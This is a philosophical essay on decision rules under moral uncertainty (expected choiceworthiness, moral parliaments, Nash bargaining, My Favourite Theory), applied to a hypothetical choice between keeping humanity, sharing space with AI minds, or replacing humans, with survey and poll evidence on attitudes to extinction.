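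Volume grows with the cube of distance, so if we could eventually reach 10 billion light years, as one participant estimated, the near region, within 1 billion light years, would be only 0.1% of the total. Few people are attached to galaxies nine billion light years away, while an impartialist values a distant star as much as a near one. Another participant asked whether the first would care about anything beyond the solar system. If not, the impartialist might have to give up even less.

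Others objected that the first person doesn't want to risk everything she cares about for a small chance of someone else's utopia. This is a good objection if the AI that would settle distant space might also destroy what is nearby, because the proposal assumes that both sides will get their share.

Participants also pointed out that some moral disagreements aren't about how to divide resources. If you object to factory farms, populating another part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for them. Someone who thinks it is murder to clear people off a planet will still think so even if other people are thriving elsewhere. Dividing space therefore suits a special obligation to humanity much better than a prohibition.

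### The moral parliament

Splitting resources is only one kind of compromise, and an agent might want a general procedure for finding others. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops a procedure that Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. In the worked case, 60 delegates represent Impartial, 25 represent Constraint and 15 represent Obligation. The delegates can propose new options, make deals, and trade votes on one question for votes on another.

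The delegates then vote, believing that a lottery will choose the winner and that each option's chance will equal its share of the vote. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. If Impartial's delegates knew this, they could use their majority to ignore everyone else. But they think 40 opposing votes would give them a 40% chance of losing, so they have a reason to negotiate.

Suppose each theory scores the options as it did under MEC, with a finite penalty for Kill. If bargaining fails, Impartial's delegates vote for Kill and the others vote for Keep.

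| Result the delegates expect | Impartial | Constraint | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: 60% chance of Kill, 40% of Keep | 60 | −60 | −36 |
| Everyone votes for Fade | 99.99 | 0 | −50 |
| Everyone votes for Share | 99 | 0 | −1 |

Obligation's delegates prefer no deal to Fade, but all three groups gain from Share. Impartial's and Constraint's delegates could vote for Fade without Obligation's delegates, but they would then expect a 15% chance of Keep, which would lower Impartial's expected score to about 85. The parliament should therefore choose Share.

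Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. Suppose two theories each assign 100 to their own best option, 0 to the other's and 45 to a compromise. MEC can never choose the compromise, whatever the credences and the exchange rate, because one of the other two options always has a higher total. But a parliament might not choose it either. With equal numbers of delegates, each side expects 50 from the lottery, so delegates who care about expected scores would reject the compromise. Share avoids this problem because, by every theory's standards, it is nearly as good as the best option.

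The parliament's choices can also form a cycle, as in ordinary voting, with *A* beating *B*, *B* beating *C* and *C* beating *A*. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but think a rule can hardly avoid fanaticism without some defect of this kind.

### Bargaining and the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. The agent first chooses a disagreement point, which is what would happen if the theories reached no agreement. For each option, she works out how much each theory gains compared with that point. She raises each gain to the power of her credence in the theory, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the highest product:

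N(*A*) = [*CW*₁(*A*) − *d*₁]^*c*₁ × [*CW*₂(*A*) − *d*₂]^*c*₂ × …

Here *d*₁ is theory 1's score at the disagreement point. An option is ruled out if its score on any theory is below that theory's score at the disagreement point. If we multiply all of one theory's scores by a million, every product grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, so one theory can't outweigh the others just because its stakes are larger.

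The disagreement point is hard to choose because moral theories don't hold talks that could break down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates. One is an imaginary outcome that gives every theory its worst available score. If we measure each gain as a fraction of the largest possible one, Share's product is 0.99 and Fade's is 0.76, while Kill and Keep get 0 because each is the worst option under at least one theory. Another candidate is a lottery that picks one theory to follow, with each theory's chance equal to the agent's credence in it. Share wins again, and Obligation rules out Fade for the same reason as in the parliament.

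A third candidate is whatever happens if the agent does nothing. If doing nothing means Keep, then Keep is the only option left, because Obligation ranks it first and has nothing to gain from any agreement. This holds even if the agent has only 1% credence in Obligation. But if AI minds are about to kill everyone and only the agent can stop them, doing nothing means Kill, and Impartial rules out every alternative. A theory can therefore still determine the outcome by favouring the default, even though the formula prevents it from doing so by assigning enormous stakes.

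The formula's answer also depends on how the agent divides up her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is equally confident in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on preventing extinction or on helping homeless people. The spending decision matters much more under utilitarianism, and the killing decision matters much more under common-sense morality. If Jenny considers both decisions together, she kills nobody and spends the money on preventing extinction, which nearly satisfies both theories. If she considers them separately, she should toss a coin for each, according to the formula.

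Someone who first asks whether to kill everyone, and only later how to divide the resources, makes the same mistake. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that an agent's options should include every plan she can decide on now. This is a sensible answer for Jenny, who can easily think about two choices at once, but it is harder to apply to the long-term future, which no single person can plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that at least one version of MEC is better than their own proposal.

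### A budget for each theory

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Many people would split their donations 60–40, but MEC usually recommends giving everything to one cause. Lloyd therefore imagines that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the donor's resources equal to the donor's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or trade with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a similar view, on which the disagreement point is each representative spending her own budget.

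Trade helps when the theories give priority to different things. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent gets 100 units of a resource now and 100 later, and is equally confident in two theories. The first gives most weight to something she can buy only now, and the second to something she can buy only later. If each theory's representative spends half the units both times, the result scores 750 on each theory. If the first theory's representative controls all the spending now and the second's controls it all later, both scores rise to 1,100. The division into near and far space is the same kind of trade, with distance in place of time.

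If the agent can divide resources as she likes, budgets give humans much more than Share does. Obligation's representative starts with 15% and can swap distant galaxies for nearby stars. Constraint's representative has 25% but doesn't mind how it is used, as long as nobody is killed. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that when a representative is indifferent between two uses of her budget, either is appropriate. Humans could therefore end up with from 15% to 40% if the only trades swap near space for far space.

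But some choices can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man in front of it. You can't half respect his right not to be pushed, because even if you could save one stranger by dangling only his legs over the track, doing so would violate that right. In such cases, the representatives get lottery tickets instead of money. Each one's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in the view it represents, and they can sign contracts before the draw. In the worked case, they would agree on Share for the same reasons as the delegates in parliament.

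### When there is no compromise

If Kill and Keep are the only options, the theories have nothing to trade, and most of these procedures protect people very poorly.

| Procedure | All four options | Only Kill and Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Moral parliament | Share | Kill |
| Bargaining, with each theory's worst score as the disagreement point | Share | 60% chance of Kill |
| Bargaining, with Keep as the disagreement point | Keep | Keep |
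| Lottery tickets | Share | 60% chance of Kill |
| Most likely result of the lottery | Share | Kill |

In the parliament, Kill wins by 60 votes to 40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories disagree about two options, and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst score, their formula selects a lottery with odds equal to the agent's credences. Someone 99% sure that killing everyone is wrong would therefore have to accept a 1% chance of doing it. They are uneasy about lotteries even when the choice is about charity, because their formula treats splitting a donation as no better than a weighted coin toss for the whole sum.

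Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about using a lottery to decide whether to push George. One of them finds it plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. This rule would stop an agent who is 90% confident that pushing George is wrong from pushing him, but it wouldn't stop an agent with 60% credence in Impartial from replacing humanity.

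Only one procedure in the table rules out Kill. It treats Keep as the default and also rules out Share. An agent who wants to allow peaceful change but not killing has to build that distinction into the procedure, but most of these procedures were designed to avoid favouring any theory in this way.

### Whether rights belong in the bargain

People who believe in constraints have a more basic objection to bargaining. Before any contract, Impartial's representative has a 60% chance of being allowed to order the killings, and the other representatives have to offer her something to give up that chance. This looks much like paying protection money. Lloyd illustrates tradable rights with gossip. If I know embarrassing things about you, you can pay me to keep quiet. That trade makes sense only if I was already entitled to gossip, and nobody is entitled to kill everyone. But if we remove killing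 from what representatives may do, we give Constraint complete authority over the question, although the agent has only 25% credence in that view.

Vote trading also misrepresents constraints. Suppose Constraint's delegates could prevent five killings by voting for one. If they accept, they treat rights violations as something to minimise, which is the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick rejected. If they refuse, as real believers in side-constraints would, they have less to bargain with. The people whose lives are at stake also take no part in the bargaining, so even a perfect agreement among imaginary delegates doesn't amount to their consent.

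Share itself doesn't require anyone to trade away a right to life, but it could displace people if the 1% were a reserve they had to move to. The proposal to give humans near space avoids this because people already live there.

The security of the human share is also doubtful. Shulman and Bostrom admit that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should want to transfer everything to them and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful. Even fair-sounding policies could have a similar effect. If governments paid every mind the same basic income, digital minds could multiply until the payment was too small to keep a human alive. Digital minds could also outvote us and change property law.

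Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. They think some limits on digital minds could be fair, because we would surely limit human reproduction too if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They are less sure whether it is acceptable to design minds to support our privileges. In defense of doing so, they argue that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to chance. This makes the design easier to defend, but, as with Nozick's natural slaves, the minds' consent does little to justify the arrangement, because their makers designed them to give it.

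An agreement between theories wouldn't secure the human share by itself. On Lloyd's account, what is appropriate depends on the agent's present credences, not those she had when the representatives made their deal. If she lost confidence in Obligation, its representative would lose influence, and she might no longer have reason to honour the split. A promise to actual people protects the share better, because it gives them a claim against her that remains even if she changes her mind about humanity.

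### What the impartial view gives up

An impartialist can object that a 1% loss is large in absolute terms. If a point on Impartial's scale is again worth 80 billion good lives, choosing Share means giving up ten times as many lives as there are people today. Bargaining formulas don't account for this, because they count a theory as 99% satisfied however many lives the missing 1% represents.

MEC does take the size of the stakes into account. If Impartial's stakes were 10,000 times larger than Constraint's, the credence in Constraint needed for Shulman and Bostrom's split to beat Kill would rise from 0.01% to 50%. For Share, it would rise to 99%.

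The best reply is to reserve a fixed amount for humans instead of a percentage. Humans who stay in the solar system need one star, however many galaxies AI minds can reach. The AI minds lose the value they could have created with that star, and this loss doesn't grow when the rest of the future does. The Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars, so one star is at most a billionth of 1% of the total. Even if Impartial's stakes are 10,000 times larger, a credence in Constraint of about one in ten million would be enough to rule out Kill.

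One star could still support a huge number of digital minds. If the energy one human uses in a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the energy that supports eight billion people could support 960 billion of them. But giving up one star's digital minds would be a small loss compared with the rest of an AI future spread across a galaxy. It would be even smaller than the loss from delay that the worked case assigns to Fade, so a split that left humans only the solar system would beat Fade under both Impartial and Obligation. That advantage might disappear if AI minds could settle other stars while the last human generation was alive, since Fade would then involve much less delay.

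## The case against hedging

Averaging, voting and bargaining all let the agent's moral doubts affect what she ought to do. But externalists think that what she ought to do depends on which moral view is true and on her information about the facts, not on her confidence in any moral view. So if Constraint is true, she must not order Kill, even if she is 99% sure of Impartial, and if Impartial is true, she should order it, even if she is 99% sure that it is mass murder.

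### Caring about the wrong thing

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) compares two women who both seem to be risking something terrible for the sake of a better meal. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for a bottle that almost certainly holds syrup but might hold arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments about meat and concluded, correctly in the story, that eating it is permissible, but she isn't certain. Weatherson thinks only Carla does wrong if she goes ahead, though he admits this view is not intuitive.

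Weatherson's argument is about motives. Carla should leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha prefers steak, and if she is right that eating meat is permissible, she isn't undervaluing the cow. Her only reason to order tofu would be to avoid doing wrong, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that good people care directly about honesty, justice and their friends, and that caring only about doing right as such is "a fetish or moral vice".

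Weatherson also gives an example in which nothing moral is at stake. Bruce is nearly sure that only health, happiness and friendship make his life go well, but he suspects that the higher pleasures of art might count for more. He would enjoy playing video games with his friends more than spending an evening at a gallery. Weatherson thinks it would be perverse for Bruce to choose the gallery because of his slight doubt, since he would be pursuing "welfare" in the abstract instead of anything that makes his life good.

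Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies that hedging requires a fetishistic motive and that such a motive is bad. He also thinks that whether someone should hedge doesn't depend on how good their motives are. That seems right, since a person who returns a lost wallet only to impress a friend should still return it. *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* argues that hedging can be a proper response to moral reasons, once we allow for the reasons people have in less than ideal circumstances.

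The charge of fetishism applies especially poorly to Kill. An agent can hold back out of concern for the eight billion people who would die, rather than for her own moral record. Their deaths are also a loss under Impartial, so she would care about them whichever view was true.

### Moral mistakes as excuses

Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) argues from blame. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, and it turns out to be poison. We don't blame her for poisoning him, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs worked the same way, anyone certain of a terrible moral view would be blameless for acting on it. Harman's counterexample is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Harman thinks that knowing he is killing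 innocent people is enough to make Max blameworthy.

Harman argues that blaming Max only for reaching such a belief carelessly understates his guilt, and that Max may not have been careless. He could have thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the arguments against him and decided that his critics had a "wimpy" morality. Ethics is hard, and people who think carefully about it still get it wrong.

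Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that the relevant probabilities are the ones a person ought to have, not the ones she happens to have. So Max's certainty is no excuse if his evidence doesn't support it. This won't satisfy Weatherson, who thinks misleading moral evidence makes no difference to what we should do either.

Krister Bykvist and his co-authors separate blame from the question of how to decide. MacAskill and colleagues call an option appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same beliefs would prefer it to the alternatives. According to a passage Lloyd quotes from their book, such an agent also cares more about serious wrongs than minor ones, so she has a reason to hedge. Max could then choose appropriately, given his beliefs, and still deserve blame. Harman may therefore be right about blame without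 having shown that the agent in the worked case should ignore her doubts.

Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, gives another reason to treat moral and factual doubt differently. Some facts may be inaccessible even in principle, whereas moral truths are in principle accessible, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. He also thinks the search for a rule is doomed because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believes nobody can solve the problem of comparing stakes across theories. *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) also offers a counterexample to hedging and attributes the problem to the assumption that such comparisons are meaningful. But access in principle is little help to an agent who has to choose now, since philosophers have argued about rights and consequences for centuries without settling the matter.

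Externalism can also recommend plainly bad acts when moral and factual beliefs depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Podgorski with an argument that externalism will sometimes recommend an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative. To see how this could happen, suppose you are evenly split between two theories, one on which you should fund medicine and another on which you should fund conservation. A sealed envelope contains a donation to one of these causes, worth 10 if the cause is right and 0 if it is wrong. You could instead split a donation between the two causes, which is worth 4 on either theory. A trickster who knows the moral truth has told you that he put the donation to the wrong cause in the envelope.

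Whichever theory is true, you think there is a 50% chance that the envelope contains the cause that theory favours. An externalist who uses these odds values the envelope at 5 and tells you to choose it, even though you know it is worthless. The case is contrived, but it shows that moral doubt can matter even to someone who cares only about doing what is actually right.

### What the victims could say

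Another of Harman's characters, Bob, has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he should, but a conservative speaker has left him 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the possible wrong is grave enough, hedging requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew he was only trying to avoid a moral risk.

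A defender of rights can make the same complaint on behalf of everyone who would die in Kill. Suppose the AI future is so large that MEC favours the killings, and the agent tells one of her victims that she did consider his right to life, at a weight of 25%. He can answer that his right is a claim against her, and that its strength doesn't depend on how confident she is in Impartial.

He is right about that, but people who hedge can agree. The agent's credence doesn't change how badly Kill would wrong him if Constraint is true. If a hunter is 60% sure that the shape in the bushes is a deer, his confidence doesn't weaken anyone's right not to be shot. But because of his doubt, he plainly shouldn't fire.

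The complaint therefore gives little support to externalism, which protects the victim only if he really has the right. If Impartial is true, externalists must say that the agent should kill him despite her doubts. In practice, he is safer with someone who hedges than with someone convinced of Impartial, who won't spare him even if Constraint is true. Harman herself presents a victim's challenge as part of the case for hedging. Someone who knowingly took a 10% risk of a grave wrong to fulfil what he thought was a minor duty could hardly defend himself by saying that he believed in the duty.

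If a right shouldn't protect the victim less as the killer's credence in it falls, then 1% credence should protect him as fully as 25%. A veto would do that, but it would also enforce claims that nobody has, at the expense of people with real ones. For example, if the speaker persuaded Bob to give slight credence to an absolute ban on women driving, a veto would stop him from keeping his promise to Sue.

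Weatherson has another argument against any veto stated as a moral rule. Suppose it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a definitely permissible alternative exists. If the agent knows this rule, is sure that Fade is permissible and thinks Kill might be wrong, she can deduce that Kill is wrong, so her credence that it is wrong can't stay at 25%. Weatherson thinks it absurd that nobody who accepted such a rule could be unsure about a hard moral question. A defender could say that ignoring the risk is irrational rather than immoral, but this no longer supports the victim's complaint that the agent has wronged him.

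That leaves a high penalty that grows with the number of victims, since each has a separate complaint. Large enough stakes would still outweigh the penalty. The complaint may help the victims more as an argument for Constraint itself. If the agent finds it convincing, her credence in Constraint should be higher than 25%.

### My Favourite Theory

Someone can reject externalism and still refuse to hedge, by following whichever theory she finds most credible. This rule is called My Favourite Theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) thinks many people who call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians behave this way. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* notes that someone who follows the rule and has most confidence in utilitarianism can simply act as a utilitarian. In the worked case, the agent's favourite theory is Impartial, so she orders Kill. A related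 rule, My Favourite Option, selects the option most likely to be permissible. This is also Kill, which has a 60% chance of being permissible.

Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014. They answered the objection that it ignores the size of the stakes by arguing that any exchange rate between theories seems arbitrary. They also argued that nobody can lead a follower of the rule through a series of trades that leaves her worse off, unless her favourite theory already has that weakness. My Favourite Option lacks this advantage, because its choices can form a cycle.

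A more awkward problem is how to count theories. For example, impartialists disagree about whether to give extra weight to the worst off, and believers in rights disagree about whether threats and theft can ever be as serious as killing. Suppose every version of Impartial still ranks Kill first and every version of Constraint still forbids it.

| How the agent divides her credence | Favourite theory | Choice |
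|---|---|---|
| Impartial 60%, Constraint 25%, Obligation 15% | Impartial | Kill |
| Impartial in three versions of 20% each | Constraint | Anything but Kill |
| Constraint also in two versions of 12.5% each | A version of Impartial | Kill |
| Impartial in five versions of 12%, Constraint in two of 12.5% | Obligation | Keep |

In every row, the agent is 60% confident overall that killing everyone would be best. It is very hard to believe that humanity's survival should depend on how finely she divides that confidence.

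Gustafsson and Torpman suggest treating two views as versions of one theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. By this standard, three versions of Impartial that might disagree in some future choice count as separate theories, so Constraint becomes the favourite. MacAskill objects with the case of someone who is almost certain that benefits to the worse off matter more, but unsure how much more. The standard splits her credence among so many versions of this view that ordinary utilitarianism, which she thinks is probably false, becomes her favourite theory.

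Gustafsson replies that if those versions clearly belong together, there must be a principled way to group them, which he could add to his rule. He adds that theories containing an arbitrary number may deserve the disadvantage. In the worked case, that disadvantage would favour an absolute constraint over a moderate one, because people who believe in a finite penalty have to divide their credence among its possible sizes. Having no number to disagree about doesn't seem a good enough reason to give absolutism more influence.

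My Favourite Option avoids this problem because it adds up all the credence behind each option, but it has a similar problem when slightly different options are counted separately. Suppose three versions of Impartial, at 20% each, recommend three slightly different ways of killing everyone. Each method is then at most 20% likely to be permissible, so Keep wins with 40%.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr proposes dividing credence among hypotheses about how valuable each option is, instead of among moral theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that this doesn't by itself provide a common unit of value. If you are uncertain because you trust two philosophers who disagree, you still don't know how to convert one philosopher's scale into the other's. But if you are uncertain because your own intuitions conflict, you may be able to express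 both hypotheses in the same unit.

He imagines Inti, who is unsure whether animal suffering matters much compared with human concerns. Refusing a fish dinner is worth −1 to her either way, while eating it is worth 1 if animal suffering is negligible and −6 if it isn't. With equal credence in each possibility, eating has an expected value of −2.5, so she should refuse. An agent who is torn about Kill could try the same exercise, but not one who merely defers to Nozick and Singer.

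Tarsney (2017), quoted by Gustafsson, offers a coarse-grained version of My Favourite Theory in which the agent first groups together all the theories whose contents allow a comparison of stakes, then follows the most credible group. Three versions of Impartial with a common unit would again count as a single group with 60% credence, so dividing Impartial no longer helps the victims. As with Tarsney's multi-stage approach, Constraint would fare better inside the group, with a small penalty on Impartial's scale, than outside it.

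### Gustafsson's retraction

Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory. Someone might find two theories equally credible and be about to read a new paper that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%, without yet knowing which. They will then choose between following the newly favoured theory, which is worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both.

Under My Favourite Theory, you follow whichever theory the paper favours. If the first theory is true, there is only a 60% chance that the paper will favour it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on the first theory. By the same reasoning, its expected value is 3.4 on the second. Always choosing the compromise has a value of 4 on both. You therefore know in advance that this rule will do worse, in expectation, than the compromise by the standards of every theory you find credible.

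The options in this example depend on what the paper says, which is a little strange. Gustafsson gives a longer version in which chance determines the options after you have read the paper, with the same result. My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, variance voting and Lockhart's method of equal ranges all fail in these cases. So does the coarse-grained version of My Favourite Theory, if the two theories are not comparable.

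You could avoid the loss by choosing a plan before you read the paper and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that you would then have to ignore new moral evidence, and that the time when you planned is no more important than the time when you act. This objection is strong for decisions about AI, because people will make them over many years while their moral views change.

MEC avoids the problem as long as the agent keeps the same exchange rate between theories throughout. Gustafsson still thinks any such rate is arbitrary. A universal scale of value doesn't help, because the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer one version to another with the same rankings and twice the stakes. He tentatively concludes that MEC might be the best approach anyway. He leaves open the alternative that it is irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory, but this doesn't tell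 a doubtful agent which theory to believe.

### Doubt about the rules themselves

Another serious worry about hedging is that we can be unsure about how to act under moral uncertainty as well as about morality (Sepielli 2018). The agent might have some credence in MEC, which favours Share in the original case, some in the Borda rule, which favours Fade, and some in My Favourite Theory, which favours Kill. She then needs a higher rule for combining them, and she may be unsure about that rule too, and so on without end.

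Externalists can use this regress to ask why the agent shouldn't rely on the true morality from the start, if she must eventually rely on a rule that applies to her whether or not she believes it. One answer is that she can at least apply a rule for handling doubt without first settling the question she is unsure about.

The economist Philip Trammell has shown that the regress can also converge by itself. Suppose two rules score Share at 40 and 80, and two higher rules compromise between those scores in different proportions, giving 50 and 70. If the next level gives 55 and 65, and every later level halves the gap, the scores approach 60. Trammell proves that an agent's evaluations of a finite set of options will converge if she can measure, at every level, how much better one option is than another, and accepts some further conditions that are too weak to pick out any particular rule.

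These assumptions exclude some rules that the agent might find credible. A rule that only ranks the options gives her no scores to bring together. If one rule scores Kill at minus infinity and another gives it a finite score, no compromise can halve the gap between them. Even when the scores do converge, the result depends on her credences in the rules, so an agent who began with more confidence in My Favourite Theory could settle on a different answer.

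## What the choice of rule turns on: credences and the cost of waiting

The agent has to put credences into whichever rule she adopts, and the worked case stipulated 60%, 25% and 15%. How much those figures matter depends on the rule. When Kill and Keep are the only options, under most rules for combining rankings she chooses Kill if she has 51% credence in Impartial and Keep if she has 49%. Under MEC, the credences matter less than the exchange rate between theories. Moving 20 percentage points of credence from Impartial to Constraint would raise the value of *k* at which Kill overtakes Fade from about 4,400 to about 11,600. That threshold less than triples, while estimates of how many lives the future could hold differ by factors of more than a trillion.

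### How philosophers divide

One source of credences is the opinion of people who study the question. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. The survey went to 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one moral theory. The options were consequentialism, deontology (which holds that duties and rights can make an act wrong even when it has the best results) and virtue ethics (which starts from what a person of good character would do).

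| View | Everyone who accepts or leans towards it | Those who chose it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Other | 18.2% | – |

An agent who set her credences by a head count would get different answers from the two columns. If she considered only deontology and consequentialism, consequentialism would get 49% of her credence from the first column and 52% from the second, which is enough to reverse a majority vote between Kill and Keep. The worked case leaves out virtue ethics, the most popular view in both columns. A person of good character presumably wouldn't have everyone killed, but virtue ethicists don't usually put a number on how much worse Kill is than Keep.

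The labels also fit the worked case badly. A consequentialist might reject Impartial because she gives priority to the worst off, or because she thinks that creating happy people doesn't make the world better. A deontologist might not believe in an absolute constraint, and the survey didn't measure how many do.

Its trolley questions are a little more relevant. When turning a runaway trolley would save five people and kill one, 63% of respondents said that one ought to turn it and 13% that one ought not to. When the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge, 22% would push him and 56% would not. Those who would push him can't consistently accept an absolute constraint on killing. The others might accept one, but someone who refuses to push a man to save five might still do it to save five million. So these figures are compatible with anything from almost no support for an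 absolute constraint to majority support. But far more respondents refused to push than endorsed deontology, which suggests that an agent who counted only deontologists would underestimate how many philosophers accept some prohibition on killing.

Even a perfect count of philosophers' views wouldn't give her a probability. About 19% of the respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, but it would be odd to conclude that God has a 19% chance of existing. Philosophers read the same books and learn from one another, so a thousand who agree don't provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Bourget and Chalmers think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't offer their results as a guide to it.

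The survey does make extreme confidence hard to defend. If people who have spent their careers on these questions disagree this much, someone who is 99% sure of Impartial should be able to explain what the others have missed. By this standard, a 25% credence in some strong prohibition on killing looks modest, and perhaps too low. But the agent can't determine from the survey whether to raise it to 30% or 50%, or how much of it should go to an absolute version of the prohibition.

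### How the public judges extinction

Experiments on the public give a different kind of evidence, about which features of extinction people object to. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who mainly counts deaths will choose the first difference, because it involves more deaths, while someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad because it also destroys the future will choose the second.

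Different groups saw different versions of the question. The table gives the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The British study had 1,251 participants in total, and the American study had 855.

| Version of the catastrophe | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| It kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
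| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any surviving humanity will have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The version about children is the closest to Fade because nobody dies early. Without the deaths in the story, twice as many British participants gave decisive weight to the end of humanity. The increase among Americans was smaller and not statistically significant. However, people in this version lose the ability to have children through a disaster, while under Fade they choose not to have them. We can't tell from the experiment how much that difference would matter.

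The last row suggests that most people give great weight to the value of the future when someone describes it to them, which is part of what Impartial requires. But the wonderful future in that version is a human one, and no version included AI minds who would inherit the world. So we can't tell whether participants cared about a good future or only a good future for humans, which is what Impartial and Obligation differ on. In a separate study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint, so support for this premise of the case for replacement was only mild.

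More recent work confirms that most people think extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples (185 and 251 people) and a Chinese sample (143 people) about human extinction in the next 100 years. In each sample, between 66% and 70% called this a bad outcome, 7% to 9% called it good, and the rest said neither. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure in our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. The first two could apply even to a painless extinction, and participants tended to think extinction bad whether or not anyone suffered.

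Their answers also varied a good deal with the question. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When the other American sample ranked eight priorities, reducing that risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Credences based on such answers would therefore depend on how the question was posed.

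### Polls about AI

Polls about AI come closer to the subject of succession. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, but people can worry about this without having a view on why it would be wrong. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same about AI replacing human decision-making. It is strange that the two figures are so close, since extinction would mean everyone's death. Respondents may have been expressing a general attitude to AI instead of weighing each danger separately.

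*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll that asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures AI companies present as success. Of the respondents, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Humans survive in these futures, so the results are about handover. People who don't want AI to run the world seem unlikely to want it to inherit the world, but none of the three polls asked whether it would be good for happier minds to take our place.

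Even a poll that asked this directly would be weak evidence about whether replacement is right. Every respondent would be human, with a stake in the answer, and nobody can poll the AI minds who would benefit. Such polls are much better evidence about consent. Constraint permits Fade because humans choose it, and these results give no sign that they would choose it. Teslo similarly argues that it is unfair to impose something so momentous on people who have no say in it.

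### What waiting could gain

An agent who can't find the right credences might prefer to put off the decision. Nobody can reverse Kill, and people could reverse Fade only for a few decades, until the last of them became too old to have children. Keep leaves every other option open, whereas Share rules out a return to Keep because that would mean killing AI persons. Leaving other options open has extra value, which economists call option value, if we might learn something before making the final choice.

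Suppose Kill and Keep are the only options, and the agent has 60% credence in Impartial, under which Kill scores 100, and 40% in views under which it scores −100. Under MEC, Kill gets 60 − 40 = 20 and Keep gets 0, so if she had to decide today, she would order the killings. But suppose another century of moral thought has a 10% chance of showing which side is right. Waiting then gives her a 4% chance of learning in time that Kill is a terrible wrong and avoiding a loss of 100 points, so it is worth 4 points. If a century's delay loses as much as the delay under Fade, one ten-thousandth of what Impartial stands to gain, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.006 points.

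This benefit exists only if she might learn something that would change her decision. It can also be swamped, because once *k* passes about 670, killing everyone now is better by MEC's standards. An agent who judges everything by her favourite theory, Impartial, sees no benefit, because on that theory the 4% is just the chance that someone will talk her out of the right act.

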